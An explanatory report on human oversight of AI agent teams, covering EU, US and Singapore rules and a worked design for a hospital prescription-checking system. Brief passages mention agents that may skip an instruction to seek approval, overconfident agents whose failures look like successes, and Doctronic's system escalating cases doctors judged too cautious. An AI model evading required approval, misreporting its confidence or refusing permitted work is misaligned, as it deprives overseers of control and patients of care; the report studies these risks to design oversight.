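A bank that starts using a team of agents in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged without these duties. But builders often replace the models in their teams within months, so whether the bank stays exempt may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change. The Act can almost certainly cover agents, because the regulation lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies that assessment bodies may have to examine.

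The same regulation weakened the Act's more general requirement that companies ensure their staff understand AI well enough. Companies must now support staff in developing that understanding, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 of the Act still requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

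### Decisions based solely on automation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the 2026 changes to the AI Act do not affect it. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

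A company can still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. In those cases, the GDPR does not require anyone to review every application beforehand.

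Having an employee sign off on whatever the software recommends may not be enough for a company to avoid Article 22. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice considered a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to lenders. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

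### Decisions reserved to professionals

Some US states go further and reserve particular decisions for qualified people. California's rules for health insurers, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), forbid software to deny, delay or modify care as medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make that judgement, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

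The law doesn't bar software from approving care. If an insurer's agents would approve 920 of 1,000 requests and refuse 80, professionals need to decide only the 80. They then spend their time on the decisions where an error could leave a patient without treatment, while the insurer bears most of the cost of wrong approvals.

California also requires an insurer that notifies a doctor of a refusal in writing to include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The law sets deadlines for decisions, usually five business days and at most 72 hours in urgent cases, but no minimum time for reading a file. An insurer could formally comply while giving its physicians too many refusals to consider properly.

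Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in August 2025, prohibits using AI to make independent therapeutic decisions or to conduct therapy with clients. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan that AI produces. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work. Unlike California's insurance rule, which applies to denials, the Illinois law applies even if the client would be happy with the AI's advice.

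### Singapore's guidance on agents

These laws cover AI in general, whereas IMDA wrote its framework specifically for agents. It is guidance that companies are free to ignore. It recommends requiring a person's approval in four kinds of situation:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, making a payment or sending a message
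- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- anything the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount

Companies would have to apply the list with some judgement. A customer-service agent can't unsend a message, but having a person approve every reply would defeat the purpose of using the agent.

IMDA also tries to prevent approval from becoming a formality. Approval requests should be short and state the risk, and for high-risk actions a company can ask the reviewer to give written reasons for approving as well as for refusing. The company should track how quickly reviewers respond and how often they overrule the agents. If no reviewer can be reached, the software should block the action. Where possible, the software should enforce the approval step, because an agent may not follow an instruction to ask for approval.

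MDDI's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), emphasises that humans are "ultimately accountable". To divide that responsibility within a company, the framework suggests that leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build, test and monitor them, security staff protect them, and users follow the rules and report problems. Each agent should also have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Tying it to another agent doesn't settle who is accountable, so every such chain has to end with a person or department.

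Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* notes that the French, British and Spanish data protection authorities have also published material on agents. In November 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to seek such an agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The proposal imposes no duties, and it is mainly about AI that could improve itself without human direction, which is a different problem from who should approve a loan.

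### A lender's team of agents

If a lender in the EU uses five agents to handle loan applications, the number of agents matters less than what each one contributes, because the AI Act and the GDPR regulate systems and decisions.

| Agent | Output | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Document agent | Income and debts, taken from payslips and bank statements | Part of the high-risk credit system |
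| Fraud agent | A warning that a document may be forged | The AI Act's credit category exempts fraud detection, but a refusal based solely on the warning could fall under Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Scoring agent | The chance that the applicant will repay | High-risk under the AI Act, and a decision under the GDPR if the lender draws strongly on it |
| Orchestrator | "Approve" or "refuse" | The decision itself, unless a person really makes it |
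| Letter agent | An explanation for the applicant | Not the decision, but the applicant may need it to contest one |

The agents serve a single purpose, so it makes sense to treat them as one system and oversee all of it, even though the lender might argue that the document agent only prepares the file. If that agent mistakes a monthly salary of €3,000 for an annual one, the scoring agent will probably give the applicant a very low score.

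The lender is responsible to the applicant under the GDPR because it decides how to use the applicant's data; the agents can't be held responsible for the refusal. Under the AI Act, the lender will also have the duties of a company that uses a high-risk system, and probably the provider's duties too if it built the team itself. If the lender bought the scoring agent from a credit agency, the agency may share responsibility, as in the SCHUFA case.

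The Bank of Singapore, one of the companies in IMDA's framework, gives its agents no authority to decide. They read tax filings, company reports and other documents and draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from. People check the work after the agents have assessed the documents and again before anyone relies on the memo. The earlier check is useful because a misread document is easier to spot then than in a finished memo. However, calling the agents' output advice does not by itself make the decision a human one. If a similar team assessed loans and officers accepted every recommendation, a court might well conclude that the agents had made the decisions.

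### Whether the overseer becomes a scapegoat

Critics object that these duties can give a company someone to blame without giving that person real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A loan officer who must approve 300 files in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If the AI team wrongly refuses an applicant, the officer's name is on the refusal, although the lender chose the software and set the workload.

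The AI Act could add to this pressure. It calls for overseers to work from the provider's instructions, and IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that how closely a person followed them will matter if the system causes harm. A company under investigation would therefore have an interest in showing that its employee did not follow the instructions.

The law places the main duties on companies. The AI Act's penalties apply to businesses that provide or use AI systems, and California's regulator can fine the insurer. The provider must make effective oversight possible, and the lender must choose overseers with the necessary competence and authority. If the loan officer had no practical way to refuse, the lender has probably broken the law as well.

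This reply works well for fines but less well for the other consequences an employee can face. The lender can still dismiss the officer, and a medical board might discipline a physician who signed hundreds of refusals without reading them. The reply also depends on records the company controls, such as how many files each officer had, what the screen showed, and what happened to officers who often overruled the agents. Without those records, an investigator may find little except the officer's approval.

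## Designing a team and placing human approval

A loan officer has 96 seconds for each file because somebody decided what the agents would do and which cases a person would see. A hospital that wants agents to check prescriptions must make the same decisions. Suppose its doctors write 1,000 prescriptions a day, and the agents look for wrong doses, dangerous combinations and unsuitable drugs before the pharmacy dispenses anything. The hospital and its figures are invented, but the evidence about real teams suggests an order for designing its system.

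### Measure one strong agent first

The hospital should start with a single agent that runs the best model available and can read the whole patient record. A team has to beat this agent's score, and the agent's mistakes show what kind of help it needs.

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi et al., 2025) tested one model, gpt-oss-120b, on the records of 277 British patients. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem that needed action, and correctly raised no alarm for 59 of the other 71. A hospital that checked only whether the model flagged the right patients would therefore find it correct for 265 of the 277 (95.7%). But its whole answer, including the proposed remedy, was right for only 130 (46.9%).

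A current model might score much higher. This one dates from August 2025, had no access to a drug reference or doctors' notes, and was tested on a sample that deliberately included many complicated patients. The kinds of mistake it made are more useful to a designer than its score. Only 25 of the 178 failures were factual, such as mistaking a heart drug for an opioid. The rest came from poor judgement about the patient or about how care works in practice. For example, a frail 80-year-old woman with heart failure had stopped four heart drugs nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting all of them. A second agent reading the same record could easily repeat that mistake. Before building a team, a designer could try the simpler remedy of giving the first agent the missing notes or letting it request them.

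When measuring the agent's performance, the hospital should also run each case several times, because the study's model raised an alarm in 37% of repeat runs after raising none at first. Pharmacists should write down their own answers before they see the agent's. The clinician in the study could see the model's output while judging cases, and agreed with 95.7% of its yes-or-no verdicts. Normand and colleagues had expected 87.8%, based on how often the model changed its own verdict between runs. They attribute the higher agreement to anchoring, the tendency to favor an answer one has already seen.

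### Add agents only where the work or the evidence divides

Teams have done best on work that splits into separate parts. One agent can quickly check a prescription for allergies, interactions and kidney dosing, so a hospital would gain little by giving each check to a different agent. A team makes more sense when agents have access to different evidence. If the hospital's privacy rules allow only one agent to read psychiatric notes, that agent can report that a patient takes lithium, which interacts with many common drugs, without sharing the notes.

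In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose dividing a task until the result of each part can be verified. They accept that delegation isn't worth the effort for some short, predictable, low-risk tasks. Their rule works well for checking whether a dose is within the limit for a patient's kidney function, but badly for the frail woman with heart failure. If her case were divided by drug, an agent could check each of the four answers against guidelines, yet together they would still be wrong for her. One agent therefore has to be responsible for the whole patient.

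### Write each role as a procedure, with limits

A real hospital project, *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System* (2025), used five agents to improve order sets, which are standard lists of tests and treatments. Each agent had a specific role with detailed instructions, and one of them did nothing but verify medications. The experiments on roles suggest that the instructions matter much more than the titles. The fictional hospital might write three roles like this:

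| Agent | Procedure | Tools and permissions | Stops when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | List current drugs, allergies, weight and kidney results, with a date and source for each | Reads all records, including psychiatric notes; changes nothing | Every item has a source or the label "missing" |
| Dose | Compare each dose and combination with the drug database, and name the rule it applied | Reads the database and the records agent's list | Every drug has a result or the label "not found" |
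| Whole patient | Decide whether the prescription suits this patient's age, frailty and aims of treatment | Reads everything except psychiatric notes; can send a case to a pharmacist but can't release it | It has made one proposal, or an essential fact is missing |

The designer also has to specify the workflow between the agents. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, this includes whether agents wait for one another and what happens if something fails. Failure handling is easy to forget. If the drug database doesn't respond, the prescription should go to a pharmacist, because otherwise the dose agent could report that it found no problem.

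Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents tend to carry out any instruction that doesn't break an explicit rule, so a misunderstanding can pass down a long chain unquestioned. They want agents to recognise ambiguous requests and challenge them. A stopping rule is less ambitious but easier to test, because the hospital can delete the weight from 50 old records and count how often the agents stop.

### Decide how expertise will count

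If several models could check kidney doses, the hospital needs a record of each model's accuracy on each kind of question to decide which answer to use when they disagree. Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, compared five models against official answers on 100 prescriptions from ten specialties. The design is worth copying, but the test should be larger. Its 270 items come to about 27 per specialty, and with so few, a model can easily look best by luck.

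Guan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Symphony-Coord*, give an upper limit on the chance of picking the wrong member from noisy scores:

P(wrong choice) ≤ Σⱼ exp(−Δⱼ² / 4σ²)

Here Δⱼ is the true performance gap between the best member and member j, and σ² measures the noise in the scores. For accuracy measured on n questions, σ² is at most 1/(4n), so each term becomes exp(−nΔⱼ²). If a rival is 5 points worse than the best member, the limit on the chance of error is 78% with 100 test questions, 8% with 1,000 and 0.7% with 2,000. The real chance is lower, but the hospital may still need hundreds of test cases for each kind of question.

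With such records, the hospital could build expertise into the team in four ways.

| Method | What it needs | What happens if the "expert" is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Send each question to the member with the best record | A long record for each kind of question | The weak member answers alone |
| Let a router learn whom to choose | Feedback on which answers were right | The router keeps choosing it if the feedback is poor |
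| Weight votes by measured accuracy | Accurate records and fairly independent errors | It can outvote better members |
| Let the expert answer first, and allow changes only on stated evidence | A way to check the evidence | Its error stands unless someone finds a fact against it |

**Routing by record** sends each question to the model with the best record on that kind of question. It is the simplest method, because a lookup table can do it. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) tested routers on 21 datasets with 33 models and found that several, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) summarises the scores. The best single model averaged 68.0% and the best router 71.9%. Choosing the best model for each dataset with hindsight would have scored 73.1%, and choosing a correct model for each question, whenever one existed, would have scored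 91.6%. Knowing which model is good at which kind of question was therefore worth about five points. Gaining the other 18 or so would require predicting which model will get a particular question right, and *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that 21 routing methods were poor at this on hard questions. More training data, larger encoders and further tuning added only 1.24 points on average.

Routers also have trouble with unfamiliar questions. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) tested them on new kinds of question and found that, ignoring cost, none beat the best single model. If a prescription is for a rare disease that the hospital's tests didn't cover, it should go to the strongest agent and then to a pharmacist.

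**A learned router.** Symphony-Coord updates its choices as results come in:

1. It scores the available agents on how well their described abilities match the task, their past success and their recent reliability, and keeps the top few.
2. It gives each of these the score xᵀθ + β√(xᵀA⁻¹x) and picks the highest. The features x include the match, workload, delay and reputation. The first term is the reward that the router predicts from its learned weights θ. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is larger when the past choices summarised in A contain few similar cases.
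3. After the work, it updates θ. An agent earns reward for a valid answer, for agreeing with the team's final vote and, where the right answer is known, for being correct. It loses some for being slow.

On 100 medical questions, a single agent scored 51%, a fixed assignment 46%, a simple vote 55% and the learned router 73%. The full system, which also used the shortlist and split questions into subtasks, scored 86%. However, always choosing the top agent on the shortlist, without any learning, scored 74%. In the main comparison, MetaGPT's fixed roles scored 84% on medical questions with the same model, against Symphony-Coord's 86%, and the two tied at 82% with another model. The results are evidence against assigning the wrong agent, but provide little evidence against well-chosen roles.

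Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a reward for agreeing with the majority can reinforce an error the agents share, so the hospital should train its router on pharmacists' verdicts instead. The uncertainty bonus is also a problem in medicine because it sends some patients' cases to agents with little track record. The hospital can let those agents answer in parallel without using their answers in the patient's care.

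**Weighted votes.** The best weights depend on each member's accuracy, so an incorrect accuracy record can make the team's decisions much worse. Suppose, using invented figures, that the kidney specialist's record shows 95% accuracy and two colleagues' records show 80% each. If votes are weighted by the log odds of being right, the specialist's weight is ln 19, or 2.94, and the colleagues' weights total 2.77, so the specialist decides every yes-or-no question. If its true accuracy on this hospital's patients is only 60%, the team is also right 60% of the time. A simple majority would have been right 83% of the time if the members' errors were independent.

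Under the **expert-first** rule, the expert's answer stands unless another agent cites something specific, such as a blood test from this morning that the expert didn't use. Software confirms that the test exists before the expert reconsiders. This should prevent the compromises that Pappu and colleagues observed, because a proposal to compromise doesn't count as evidence. They did not test this rule, which is a proposal based on their findings.

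It also gives a wrongly chosen expert a lot of power. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where large differences in standing can stop junior crew from speaking up, and suggest that agents may be similarly unlikely to challenge a request. This is consistent with the treatment chain in which praise for a biased clinician led to the wrong plan every time. The hospital can reduce the risk by leaving words such as "senior" out of the other agents' instructions and having them record their own answers before they see the expert's.

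### Add a check that can verify the work

*A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) describes PharmGraph-Auditor, a system that checks prescriptions against a drug knowledge base. One part of the knowledge base covers constraints, such as a maximum dose, and another covers relationships, such as which drugs interact. The language model must base each step of its reasoning on an entry in the knowledge base that a pharmacist can look up.

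A check like this could have caught the heart drug that the NHS system mistook for an opioid. But factual errors made up only 14% of that system's failures, and a database can't establish whether a frail patient should restart four drugs. Crude rules also create false alarms. One patient was deliberately prescribed both 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg of ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, because no single tablet contains the intended 3.75 mg. The NHS system treated the second prescription as a duplicate. A check that adds the doses before comparing them with the limit would have accepted both prescriptions.

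### Compare the team with its best member

The single agent from the first step should now get the same records, drug database, software check and computing budget as the team. Both should process the same past prescriptions.

Suppose the team is right in 30 of 1,000 prescriptions where the single agent is wrong, and the agent is right in 18 where the team is wrong (again invented). The team is 1.2 percentage points more accurate, but if the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about one time in nine. The hospital should also look at which errors changed, because a team that fixes 30 harmless errors and introduces one potentially fatal one is worse. It should keep the single agent unless the team is clearly better on serious errors or the hospital needs separate agents to protect private records.

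### Place approval by severity, reversibility and checkability

Besides severity and reversibility, Tomašev and colleagues list verifiability, which is how hard and costly it is to check the result. The fictional hospital might use all three to place approval as follows:

| Proposed action | Harm if wrong | Can staff undo it? | Can software check it? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renew a blood-pressure tablet at the same dose | Usually mild | Usually | Mostly | None beforehand; pharmacists check a sample |
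| Lower an antibiotic dose because of poor kidney function | Possibly serious | Partly | Yes, with a recent blood test | Pharmacist if the test is old or missing |
| Stop a drug that controls heart rate | Possibly severe | Not reliably | No | Pharmacist, before the change |
| Inject chemotherapy | Possibly fatal | No | Only partly | Pharmacist and prescriber, before the dose |

A clinician judged that if staff had followed the NHS system's recommendations without review, 92% of its errors would have caused no harm or mild harm, and 7.5% moderate harm. Only one error could have caused severe harm. The system recommended stopping verapamil immediately and failed to account for the drug's role in controlling the patient's heart rate. A hospital that required approval only for starting drugs would have missed this error. Blocking a prescription can be just as dangerous, for instance when it delays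 an antibiotic for a patient with sepsis.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that approval requests can be too frequent, too technical, or too late to affect the decision. It recommends asking for human approval where a person's judgement could change the outcome, and using code for checks it does better. So while the patient is still taking the heart drug, the pharmacist should see why it was originally prescribed and any objection from another agent.

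### What a review is worth

For the remaining cases, the hospital can compare the benefit of a review with its cost. Review pays when

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of the review

As an invented example, suppose the agents are wrong on 2% of prescriptions, a pharmacist catches 60% of those errors, an average error costs $5,000, and a review costs $15, including the delay. Review then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.60 × $5,000 = $60 per case, four times its cost, and would break even at an error rate of 0.5%. In a real comparison, *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that a pharmacist working with a language model reached 61% accuracy. On errors that could cause serious harm, the pair was 1.5 times as accurate as a pharmacist alone.

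The simple rule leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. If the pharmacist wrongly changes 0.5% of the correct decisions, and those mistakes cost as much as the agents' do, the benefit of review falls by $24.50 per case, to $35.50. The rule also ignores that the pharmacist may catch the same errors as the software. The pharmacist alone would catch 12 of the 20 errors in 1,000 prescriptions. If a new software check catches ten of those 12 first, the pharmacist can catch only two of the remaining ten. The benefit of review is then $10 per case, less than its cost. The hospital should therefore measure what reviewers catch after all other checks have run.

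Even when review is worthwhile, the hospital may not have the staff. Reviewing 1,000 cases a day at four minutes each takes about 67 hours. If a pharmacist can review carefully for five hours a day, the hospital would need 13 or 14 pharmacists. If they caught 60% of errors, eight a day would still reach patients.

Money is also a poor measure of some harms. An average loss of $5,000 could mean that every error costs $5,000, or that one error in 1,000 kills a patient whose life the hospital has valued at $5 million. The formula gives the same result in both cases. If the hospital based its figure on lost earnings, the death of a retired patient would count for almost nothing. The patient also bears most of the harm, while the hospital pays for the review. The hospital should therefore first list the actions that always need approval, including any that the law reserves for a professional,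 and use the formula only for the rest.

### Escalate the doubtful cases

Suppose the hospital has 20 hours a day for review, enough for 300 cases. If 100 cases are severe enough to need approval, it has to choose which 200 of the remaining cases to review. The usual idea is to pick those in which the agent's confidence is lowest.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out when a weaker "junior" model should hand a task to a stronger "senior" one. While the junior writes, a program uses signals such as its uncertainty about each next word to estimate B, the chance that its finished answer will be right. Let q be the senior's accuracy, γ the cost of escalating and L the cost of a wrong answer. Once the junior has finished, keeping its answer has an expected cost of (1 − B)L and escalating costs γ + (1 − q)L, so the program should escalate if

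B < q − γ/L

If the senior is right 90% of the time and escalating is 15% as bad as an error, the threshold for escalating is 75%. Earlier on, it can be worth waiting for more evidence.

Shaikh tested a simplified version on 257 programming tasks. The junior alone solved 62.3% and the senior 80.9%. Escalating 37% of the tasks to the senior, on average less than a third of the way through the junior's answer, raised the success rate to 74.7%. The two models together wrote about as many tokens as the junior would have alone, although the senior's tokens cost more. The senior also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the junior failed. Escalation helps most when the next reviewer knows something the first doesn't, as is often true of a pharmacist who can phone the ward.

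The method fails when the agent is wrong but confident. In a simulation, Shaikh made 30% of the junior's failures look like successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of cases escalated fell from 47% to 37%. A hospital in this position would see its pharmacists' workload shrink and might conclude that the agents had improved. Overconfidence also accounted for the most failures in the NHS study.

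### When the experts are overloaded

Escalating one case also delays the others. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) describe a system that accounts for this delay. It sends a case to an expert if the expected cost of the model's error is greater than the cost of the review plus the cost of delaying later cases. As the queue grows, a case has to be more doubtful to qualify. In the fictional hospital, suppose each case already waiting adds $1.50 to the cost of another review. With an empty queue, review breaks even at an error rate of 0.5%. With 30 cases waiting, review costs $60 and breaks even at 2%.

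In their model, the system issues the AI's answer when the queue is full. That could be acceptable for a routine renewal, but a hospital should hold a high-risk prescription until someone has looked at it and keep a pharmacist on call for urgent ones.

Saketos and colleagues measured confidence by having a model answer each question 20 times and counting how often the answers agreed. Even when all 20 answers agreed, two small models were right only 79% and 68% of the time on medical exam questions. Below full agreement, the score was almost no help in predicting accuracy.

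The system could learn this from experts' corrections, but it gets corrections only for the cases it escalates. If it initially overestimates the accuracy of its confident answers, it accepts them without review and the overestimate persists. Saketos and colleagues solve this by assuming the lowest plausible accuracy for each level of confidence until the system has enough reviews. But they assume that the accuracy at each level never changes. A new model or a new drug could change it after the system has stopped sending confident cases for review.

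### Keep sampling the confident ones

The hospital should therefore review some confident cases at random for as long as the system runs. It could spend its 300 daily reviews on the 100 high-severity cases, the 165 most doubtful of the rest, and 35 chosen at random from the remaining 735. If pharmacists find no errors in n random cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below the 0.5% break-even point would therefore take 600 random reviews with no errors found, or about 17 days at 35 a day. If pharmacists miss 40% of errors, it would take 1,000 reviews, or about 29 days.

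Utah is trying a staged version of this with real patients, letting the AI company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic's system can't issue new prescriptions, handle controlled drugs or change treatment, and in the first phase a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. Fortune (2026) reports that this phase covers the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, after which doctors check 10%. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* instead describes the second stage as a review of the next 1,000 patients after the fact. Even if 250 renewals contained no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1.2%.

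Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When it declined to renew and escalated the case, doctors considered it too cautious 31% of the time. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases, and the state has since started an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly figures on how often doctors agree with refusals as well as renewals. Without the refusal figures, the state couldn't tell whether the system was safe because it judged well or because it refused too many patients.

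Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more. The earlier agreement rates were measured before any such change, so the cases it affects should go back to full review. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, warns that organisations under pressure keep handing more work to agents, and recommends that they routinely take work back. It also advises teams to set aside time for review and to record error rates, review times and wrongly accepted outputs. The fictional hospital could decide before launch that one serious error in the random sample restores full review for that class of drug, so that nobody has to argue for it when the queue is long.
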